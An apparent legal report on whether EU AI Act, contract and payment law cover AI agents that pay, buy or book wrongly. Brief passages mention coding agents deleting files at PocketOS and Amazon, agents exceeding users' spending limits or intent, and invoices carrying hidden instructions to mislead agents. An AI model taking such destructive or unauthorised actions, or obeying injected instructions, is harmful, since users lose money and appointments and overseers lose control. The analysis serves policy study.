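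Removal can also prevent a wrong payment when the deception begins on a public page. If someone reports a fake shop, such as one of the copies of the Russell & Bromley website, and the host takes it down, no agent can pay there. A forged invoice sent by e-mail is harder to stop this way because it sits in a private inbox, where nobody else can see or report it.

Hidden marks would help less against fake shops. An agent could check a page for them more easily than a person, but they show only that AI made the content. Honest shops use AI to write product descriptions too, and a fraudster can copy a genuine shop's text and photographs without using AI.

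### When silence is a gap

Defenders of content rules can reply that nobody meant those rules to govern payments or bookings. The European Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce risks such as impersonation, misinformation and fraud, so that people can make informed decisions. Wrong transfers and lost appointments happened long before AI, and other laws deal with them. On this view, content rules leave a gap only if payment law, contract law and other relevant laws also fail to cover these harms.

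The reply is consistent with how different areas of regulation address different harms. In Reed and colleagues' comparison, platform law targets harm from shared content, data protection law targets unfair use of personal data, and financial regulation targets poor service to customers and instability in the financial system. Platforms' own policies have a similarly limited scope. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 40 platforms between April and June 2025 and found that just over two-thirds of the platforms said explicitly how they govern AI-generated content. Their measures included moderation, labels and limits on earning money from such content. None of the six types of measure in the study covered purchases or bookings, which social networks had little reason to include.

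The reply is convincing as a point about law, but a company's compliance with content rules is still not evidence that its agent is safe. An agent could identify itself as AI on every call, mark every e-mail as AI-generated and still send €1,200 to a stranger. Similarly, according to recital 137 of the AI Act, meeting Article 50 does not make the use of a system lawful. It is easy to mistake compliance for safety at present, because users already see the labels, while the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

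Whether there is a gap in the roofer's case therefore depends mainly on whether the bank or, failing that, the agent's provider must refund a payment that the customer's own agent ordered. In the scan case, the patient needs another early appointment, which neither a refund nor court-awarded compensation a year later could provide.

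## Does the EU's AI Act reach agents?

Article 50 is a small part of the EU's AI Act, which also bans some uses of AI, sets safety requirements for others and places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose models. The Act is modelled on EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers check products such as toys and lifts against set requirements before selling them. It covers almost every agent, but what a company says its agent is for largely determines whether the company must do anything to prevent a wrong payment.

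### Agents as AI systems

The Act has no legal category called "agent". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including content and decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide for companies that sell agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that an agent meets every part of this definition. For example, a household agent infers from a bill what the user owes, and its payment order changes a bank balance.

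The European Commission agrees that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and the interface around the model makes the whole product an AI system.

Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself, because each part of the Act has its own scope and start date:

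| Part of the Act | What it covers | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring | Do not sell or use such systems | February 2025 (nudification: 2 December 2026) |
| Chapter V | General-purpose AI models | Documentation for all models, and risk assessment and security for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50 | Systems that talk to people or generate content | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026 |
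| High-risk rules, Annex III | Listed uses, such as sorting job applications | Risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, Annex I | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission considers the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities especially relevant to agents. These bans could apply to a shopping agent that pressures a confused elderly user into ruinous purchases, but not to one that copies the wrong account number by mistake.

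In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a published standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

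### High-risk status depends on intended use

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to check that product. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

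The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary payments, shopping or diary management. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine types. An accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk, even if it runs on the same technology.

Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This works well for software sold to screen CVs, but a general agent can screen CVs even if nobody advertises it for that. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out one possible answer, which is that users define a general tool's intended purpose because they decide what to do with it. This reading would keep most general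 agents out of the high-risk class, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the provider's intention.

By contrast, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes what the disclaimer forbids. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity. But the guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and will not bind the courts even in final form.

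Given this approach, Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general agents either to exclude areas such as employment, credit and healthcare, both by contract and by technical restrictions, or to build for the strictest rules they can foresee. Exclusion is probably cheaper, so many companies are likely to choose it.

Other ways to avoid the high-risk class are narrower. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that only files documents, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's class because the system's purpose stays the same.

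Companies classify their own systems, and regulators do not approve most of them before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

### Duties for the underlying model

Chapter V of the Act applies to the developer of the model inside an agent, whatever people use the agent for. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a developer might satisfy this last duty with a few general caveats, and that those companies have little power to demand more.

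Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this class by default. The Commission can add others, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that choice.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign, so it must find another way to show that it meets any duties that apply to its models. The code suits agents better than much of the Act does, because it requires signatories to test models together with tools and scaffolding. A test could have an agent handle customer requests over a long period while the developer watches for unintended actions. Signatories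 must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have significant effects across the EU market or society and be able to spread at scale. One wrong payment is far too small to qualify. Thousands of identical wrong payments, caused by a flaw in one popular model, would come closer. But the risk must also stem from the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can misread account numbers too.

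### Who counts as a provider or deployer

In the Act, "provider" covers both the company that builds a general-purpose model and the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Here, the first is still called the developer and the second the provider. A company that adapts someone else's model does not usually become its developer. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at an adaptation that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original.

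A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that uses an agent to sort applications is a deployer, but someone who has an agent pay the household bills is not. The companies behind the tools an agent uses, such as a payment service or a booking system, may have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act mostly relies on contracts to make these companies share information about risks.

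Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must help a deployer that makes such a change of purpose by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But it owes no help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Such an exclusion can therefore keep a provider out of the high-risk rules and also free it from helping a customer who becomes subject to them.

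### Three versions of the household agent

In the simplest case, the agent pays household bills, and its provider has clearly excluded every use listed in Annex III. The agent is then an AI system but not a high-risk one. Its provider must avoid the banned practices and comply with Article 50, and the model's developer must meet the duties for models. The user has no duties as a deployer. None of these duties requires anyone to test how often the agent pays the wrong account, or to make it check a new account number before paying.

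In the second version, an employer gives the same agent 200 applications for a warehouse job and asks for the best 20. Annex III covers this use even if a manager makes the final decision. The exception for minor tasks will rarely apply, because ranking people by their skills and history normally involves profiling.

If the provider had advertised the agent for all kinds of office work and excluded nothing, the provider would have the main duties under the draft guidelines. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety test for agents, reaches the same conclusion about an employee who uses a general agent to filter applications. The employee starts the high-risk use, but human involvement cannot change what the system is for.

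From 2 December 2027, the provider would have to:

- manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the agent's life;
- check its training and test data for bias;
- build in logs and a means of human oversight;
- declare how accurate the agent is, and protect it against faults and attacks;
- assess the agent against the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database before sale.

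The employer would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the agent, monitor it and tell applicants about its use. If the agent contributed to a rejection, the applicant could ask the employer to explain the agent's role.

If the provider had clearly excluded recruitment, the employer would have changed the agent's purpose and would take on the provider's duties. A small firm would then have to assess software it did not write, and Article 25 would give it no right to the provider's help.

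In the third version, nobody deliberately chooses a high-risk use. Suppose the user also runs a café and tells the agent to make sure somebody covers the Saturday shifts. None of the staff are free, so the agent posts a job advert and ranks the 30 replies. This is recruitment, although the user never mentioned hiring.

If the provider did not exclude high-risk uses, the agent was already high-risk when it went on sale, and the provider's duties do not change. If the provider excluded recruitment, it is unclear who has those duties. Article 25 shifts them to whoever changes the system's purpose, but the owner only set a goal, and the agent chose to rank applicants to reach it. A court might decide that the owner changed the purpose by using the ranking, or that the provider's exclusion was not genuine because the agent could easily ignore it. If the court accepted neither argument, nobody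 would owe the applicants the protections of the high-risk rules. Providers can avoid this problem by making the agent stop when a task turns into judging applicants.

### Agents that change after sale

An agent assessed before sale may behave differently a year later. Under Article 3(23), a change that the original assessment did not foresee can be a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

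Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent. Choosing between documented tools is normal behaviour if the provider tested for it. Learning that alters the model may be a substantial modification. Gradual drift is the hardest to classify. It can occur when stored memories slowly change how an agent acts, or when the agent combines its tools to do jobs nobody documented. Product-safety law treats a modification as a single event, such as a software update, but drift has no obvious date.

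To detect drift, a provider would need to take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and compare its behaviour with that of the tested version. Nannini and colleagues argue that without these records, the provider cannot show that the agent still meets the Act's requirements. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

They described this as the current legal position in April 2026. The high-risk rules have now been postponed, so they will not keep such an agent off the market before December 2027. Agents already on sale may be exempt for longer, because the rules apply to older systems only after a significant change in design. Providers and regulators will therefore have to decide whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as such a change.

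### How well the high-risk duties fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues mostly examine high-risk agents that run on a model with systemic risk. The Act's requirements are strictest for these agents, but the researchers still find weaknesses in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

On performance, they object that Article 15's accuracy requirement assumes there is a correct answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance need, speed and local priorities, so testers can't simply count its errors. The same problem arises in ranking job applicants, but much less in paying bills, because an account number is either right or wrong. The accuracy duty would suit a household agent well if the Act classified it as high-risk.

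Article 15 also requires robustness, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider more useful for agents. But the Act links it mainly to technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had no technical fault that a backup could have fixed.

On misuse, Gardhouse and Oueslati seem to read the Act too strictly when they object that it lists familiar attacks, such as tampering with training data, but not prompt injection. The list is not exhaustive, and it includes inputs designed to make a model err, which fairly describes an invoice with hidden instructions.

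Nannini and colleagues derive a much firmer duty from Article 15. They argue that the software around a model must make deleting files impossible. Telling the model not to delete them is not a security control, because it may ignore the instruction. Similarly, an agent that only summarises e-mails should have no way to send them. This duty could have prevented the deletions at PocketOS and Amazon, but Article 15 would not have applied because both involved coding agents, which are not normally high-risk.

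The privacy rules in Article 10 deal mainly with data that a provider uses to train and test a system before sale. A household agent gathers most of its personal data after sale. It may need to give a clinic the user's medical history, for example, but should not pass on bank balances it has also seen. The Act mostly leaves the handling of such data to data protection law.

On equity, the Act requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess borrowers or price life and health insurance, but not to most private employers. The Act also has no binding rule on unequal access to good agents, although a weaker agent can cost its user money, as it did in Anthropic's market experiment.

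Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stop them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. Deployers decide which accounts and tools an agent can use, so those with the most control over its daily work have light duties.

### Two levels of enforcement

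National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of the high-risk rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendment, it also supervises an AI system when the same company built both the system and the model it runs on. The AI Office would therefore supervise Dots, which OpenAI builds on its own models. If a start-up built a similar agent on an OpenAI model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model.

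This division could slow an investigation when nobody knows whether the model, the scaffolding or an outside tool caused a wrong payment. Companies must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between it and their system or model, but each may have only some of the evidence.

Both levels can demand documents, impose fines and order a product off the market, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that they have enough staff to use these powers. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, who worked on research and innovation as well as enforcement. It paid technical specialists roughly $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

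The Act gives people harmed by an agent no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws.

### A definition is not a duty

The Commission claims that the Act's definitions cover agents. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that they cover most agents, but criticize the duties that follow. Nannini and colleagues show that those duties can be demanding, but mainly for high-risk agents.

For the household agent whose provider excluded every listed use, the Act contains no duty that would have stopped the €1,200 payment to a stranger or the cancellation of the scan. Other EU safety laws may not fill this gap. Nannini and colleagues think the general rules on consumer products probably do not cover stand-alone software. The Cyber Resilience Act covers such software, but it deals with security, and nobody had hacked this agent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires providers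 to prevent such an agent from causing harm in normal operation.

If the provider instead leaves the listed uses open, the agent is high-risk under the draft guidelines. From December 2027 its provider must then meet Article 15's accuracy standard, which could reasonably extend to account numbers. The duty to manage risks under Article 9 covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, which fits a cancelled scan better than a lost €1,200. The household's protection would therefore depend on whether the provider had ruled out uses unrelated to paying a roofer, such as sorting job applications.

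The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a new act of Parliament and Council. But a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Agents that book or cancel medical care might qualify. Agents that only pay bills would be harder to add, because their mistakes mostly cost people money.

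## Is a purchase or booking made by an agent binding on the user?

A purchase or booking made by an agent usually binds the user, because the law already accepts that software can make contracts. If an agent orders the wrong dishwasher, the shop can normally hold the user to the order, so the user's best protection is often a right to cancel.

### Contracts without a click

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts generally judge both by the parties' outward words and actions, so a shop does not have to prove what the buyer was thinking. A sale from a vending machine is a contract even though nobody at the company that owns the machine knows about it, and when an AI agent makes the purchase, the buyer may not know about it either.

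The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute for US states, covers contracts made by programs. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The act defines an "electronic agent" as any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but their conduct can show that they did.

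The federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, has a similar rule, but the program's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when it is. Under UETA's official commentary, the program is its user's tool, and the intention to make a contract comes from the "programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that the developer programs an AI agent but somebody else uses it, and their aims may differ. The firm doubts that this alone would free the user from the contract, but expects harder disputes if the aims are further apart.

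The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under Article 5, a contract cannot fail "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under the official guide published with the text (UNCITRAL, 2025), this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers has much of the control, but the user benefits, so the purchase is more likely to be attributed to the user.

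The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) has no legal force until a state enacts it, and consumer protection law takes precedence over it. The General Assembly's resolution, which members adopted without a vote, only recommends that states consider the Model Law.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told the agent to do, and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. The principal must also honour a purchase made with apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own words or conduct make it reasonable for the seller to believe that the agent may make the purchase.

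Suppose a café owner lets an assistant order from a wholesaler every week, then privately tells the assistant to stay under €500. If the assistant orders €700 of goods, the wholesaler can enforce the order as long as it didn't know about the limit. The owner can then try to recover the difference from the assistant.

Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot agree to anything, owe duties or pay compensation. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

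The reasoning behind apparent authority still applies. A user who stores a card in a shop account and gives an agent the login makes the agent's orders look like the user's own. A spending limit that appears only in the user's instructions does not change what the shop sees. Actual authority matters less to the shop, but it is still useful for judging whether the agent did what the user wanted.

The remedies against a disobedient human agent do not work against an AI agent. The café owner can sue or dismiss the assistant, and a wholesaler can often sue someone who falsely claimed to have authority. Neither can sue a program, so disputes fall to the user and the provider. Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems, such as agents that know more than their users, have wide discretion and may not be loyal. He warns that the usual solutions (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not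 work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, calls developers "shadow principals", a category agency law does not have, because they influence the agent out of the user's sight.

Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic, arguing that ordinary software engineering can constrain an AI agent more firmly than the law disciplines a human one. For example, a payment service can refuse every charge above €500, whereas a human assistant can ignore an instruction not to spend more than that. But a spending cap does not stop an agent from buying the wrong dishwasher for less than €500.

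### When a mistake undoes the contract

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent avoid its effect if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* is one state's enacted version.

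This rule protects a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. It probably does not protect a shopper whose own agent enters the 10, because it covers errors "made by the individual". According to the official commentary, the general law of mistake governs most errors by an electronic agent. The exception is when the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That party can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A provider and a shop could build such a check into their software, but it is unclear whether that would count as an agreement by the user.

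Under the general American law of mistake, a buyer who alone was mistaken can usually cancel only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Article 8 of the Model Law applies a similar idea to automated systems. The shop cannot rely on an agent's action if two conditions are met:

- the user "could not reasonably have expected the action";
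- the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Reed and colleagues mention only the second condition in their summary of the rule. Article 8 is also optional for states enacting the Model Law, and the parties can agree to exclude it. A shop could therefore remove this protection in its standard terms unless consumer law prevented that.

The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn more about agents. UNCITRAL says information given to the user about how the system works can be relevant, although users may not readily understand it. If every agent comes with a warning that it makes mistakes, a shop could argue that the user should have expected a wrong order. The user could reply that a general warning does not make an order for ten dishwashers foreseeable.

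### Quoine v B2C2: mistaken trades between programs

In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided the best-known case on mistaken trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2's program then used a fallback price that its programmer had set for such a situation, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate.

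Meanwhile, Quoine's software began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2 then sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price. That defence required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from writing the program until the trades took place, and found that he had not set the price to exploit other people's mistakes. The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have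 thought on learning of the trades, and he thought such a trader would have recognised an obvious error.

The programs in this case were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the court could connect the result to the programmer's choices. A general-purpose agent chooses its own steps, and its developer has probably never considered this shop or its dishwashers. The court did not decide whose knowledge would count for such an agent. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the user's state of mind to the Model Law, but left the matter to judges. The case also involved professional traders, and B2C2's program had followed its instructions, so the court did not have to consider a consumer whose agent went against their instructions.

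### Moffatt v Air Canada: a chatbot's wrong statement

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow this.

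In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website (Hacker and Holweg, 2026, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*).

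Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information that another person relies on. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a binding offer of a discount. Moffatt booked the flights, so the case did not involve software that bought something. The ruling makes it harder for a business to deny responsibility for its chatbot, but it does not bind other courts or settle whether consumers are responsible for what a purchasing agent buys.

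As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a consumer must pay for a purchase that an AI agent got wrong. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, July 2026) lists the validity of contracts made through agents among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. Rulings may be lacking partly because mainstream agents ask for approval before they buy, which makes the purchase look like the user's own decision.

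### Making the limits visible

EU law requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but leaves most questions about responsibility and mistakes to national law. Hacker and Holweg think existing national rules can generally attribute an agent's declarations to the person who deploys it. They see two gaps. The consequences of an error differ from country to country, and the law sets few clear limits on what an agent may do. One of these few limits is in German business law, which prevents a company's general representative from selling the company's land.

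One proposed EU regime would normally require users to honour contracts made by their agents, unless the other side acted in bad faith or the agent had evidently exceeded its authority. The law would also list transactions that no agent may conclude or that need extra safeguards, such as those above €1 million in some sectors. For everything else, users would choose a standard grade of authority, shown to people as a traffic-light colour and to other software as machine-readable data. A shop would not be bound by a user's private limits on the agent if it had no reason to know of them.

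A household would benefit more from visible limits than from the list, because few household purchases come near €1 million. If the agent's credentials included the limit "one appliance, up to €500", the shop's software could reject an order for ten. This would give the shop more detail than a colour would.

Hacker and Holweg's own example is less convincing. They suggest that a label could have allowed Air Canada's chatbot to give information and sell tickets but not to grant rebates, so that any promise of a rebate would have been void. But Moffatt won because the chatbot gave him wrong information, and the label would still have allowed it to give information.

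### Disclosures and buttons designed for people

EU law requires online shops to give consumers certain information before a sale, including the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (Busch, 2025) argues that these rules must adapt because they assume a person will evaluate the information. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, by Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher in The Regulatory Review, makes a similar argument about American law, where rules on false advertising, loan terms and nutrition labels all assume that somebody is deliberating.

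The loss may be smaller than it seems, because long disclosures already overwhelm many people. Busch thinks agents could even make disclosure work better, since they can read far more and pick out what matters to a particular user. He suggests giving them fuller information in machine-readable form. This would help only if the agent had information about its user's priorities. An agent can read "non-refundable" correctly and still book if it hasn't been told that the user might need to cancel.

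Whether an order binds the consumer can also depend on the design of the checkout page. Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires shops to ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge their obligation to pay, usually with a clearly labelled button. If the shop does not, the order does not bind the consumer. According to Busch, it is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer.

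Some agents browse a shop's website and click the same button a person would. Others send orders directly to the shop's software without using a button. A consumer could argue that an order sent directly is not binding, even though the same purchase through the website would be. Busch wants the law to clarify that an agent can acknowledge the payment. That would give shops certainty, but it would also remove an argument that could free some users from unwanted orders.

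Busch makes a similar point about the button that EU shops must now provide for withdrawing from a contract and suggests an equivalent that software can use. This gap is less serious, because a consumer can also withdraw by sending a clear statement, such as an e-mail.

### Three orders that went wrong

Suppose a household agent buys through a shop's website and does not ask for approval. In the first case, it orders a dishwasher of the wrong width. In the second, it orders ten dishwashers instead of one. In the third, the user asks for "the earliest appointment" and the agent books one at a private clinic for a non-refundable €250.

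| Order | Must the user honour it? | Right to cancel in the EU | Right to cancel in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dishwasher | Almost certainly | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Usually only under the shop's returns policy |
| Ten dishwashers | Probably, unless the shop should have noticed the mistake | Yes, within 14 days of delivery | Usually only under the shop's returns policy |
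| Private clinic | Probably | Not under the Consumer Rights Directive | Usually only under the clinic's terms |

The shop sells dishwashers of both widths and cannot know that this user has a narrow kitchen, so the law of mistake is unlikely to help. The Consumer Rights Directive does help, because it lets a consumer withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the user usually pays for the return, which can be expensive for a large appliance. The shop can also deduct money from the refund if the user has done more than inspect and test the machine. The user could not withdraw if the agent had ordered something made to measure, such as a kitchen worktop.

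US federal law gives buyers no general right to cancel an online purchase. Its cooling-off rule covers certain sales made at people's homes or in temporary locations, but not online orders.

A shop should be suspicious of an order for ten dishwashers to a private flat, but not of one for ten boxes of dishwasher tablets. In a similar example from Proskauer, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. If the shop's software accepts the order automatically, the result may depend on whose knowledge the court considers. Under Article 8 of the Model Law, the test is what a reasonable person in the shop's position would have known, so automation would be a poor excuse. Under the majority's approach in Quoine, the court might instead consider the knowledge of the shop's programmer, who would not have known about the order.

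An EU consumer can avoid that dispute by withdrawing from the purchase in time. But the shop can hold back the refund until it gets the goods or proof that the consumer has sent them. A consumer who paid €4,800 for ten dishwashers at €480 each could be without that money for several weeks.

The clinic booking is the hardest for the user to get out of. A human assistant who knew that the family always used a public hospital would probably have asked before spending €250, and may have had no actual authority to book without asking. But the clinic knew nothing about the family's habits and received an ordinary booking. The user had also literally asked for the earliest appointment, and so would struggle to show that the clinic should have noticed a mistake.

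The Consumer Rights Directive does not apply to healthcare, so the user cannot rely on its right to withdraw or its protection on payment buttons. National law may offer better protection. The user could also challenge the non-refundable clause under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, especially since they cancelled within the hour, when the clinic still had time to fill the slot. If that fails, the clinic can keep the €250, and the user would have to seek the money from the bank or the agent's provider.

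## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly?

Banks must usually refund money that a thief takes. They do not owe the same refund for an authorised payment, which the law treats as the account holder's own. In the United States, the UK and the EU, a user whose agent overspends will probably bear the loss. None of the three has a clear rule on who bears the loss when a fraudster tricks the agent.

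### How US law limits a customer's loss

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It leaves out business accounts and most wire transfers. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes it with official comments on how to apply it. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if:

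- a person other than the consumer initiated it;
- that person had no actual authority to do so;
- the consumer received no benefit from it.

The last condition matters when an agent makes a mistake. If it pays the electricity company twice, the user gets a credit on the next bill, and a bank could call that credit a benefit.

A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

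For transfers that do count as unauthorised, the customer's maximum loss depends on how quickly they report the problem. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen access device:

| When the customer tells the bank | Most the customer can lose |
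|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus all transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

In one of Benton's examples, a customer learns on Monday that a thief has taken their debit card. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the customer calls the bank on Friday. The customer owes $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second, or $500 in total. A call on Wednesday would have prevented the second payment and cut the customer's loss to $50.

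These limits apply even when the customer was careless, so a bank cannot make a customer bear more of the loss for writing the PIN on the card. It also cannot raise the limits in its account terms. If the dispute goes to court, the Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised.

### Is an agent a "person"?

According to one of the official comments, if a customer gives a relative or co-worker an access device and permission to make transfers, and that person exceeds the permission, the customer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank. Suppose a father gives his son a debit card to buy $50 of groceries, and the son spends $500. The father bears the whole $500 loss. The $50 cap on liability for unauthorised payments does not apply because the payment does not count as unauthorised.

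An agent that ignores a spending limit looks much like the son, but the comment refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. No regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid.

A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, so the customer initiated the transfer. It could also argue that the agent's provider, which is an organisation and therefore a person, initiated the transfer using access the customer had given it. Under both arguments, the customer bears the loss when an agent overspends, so the meaning of "person" makes little difference here.

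Whether the law treats the provider as a person with access to the account or the agent as merely the customer's tool matters more after the customer has tried to stop the agent. If the provider is the person with access, a phone call to the bank makes any later transfer by the agent unauthorised, and the limits on the customer's liability apply. If the agent is merely a tool, the bank could argue that the customer is still paying, although that is hard to believe when the customer has just told the bank to refuse the agent's payments.

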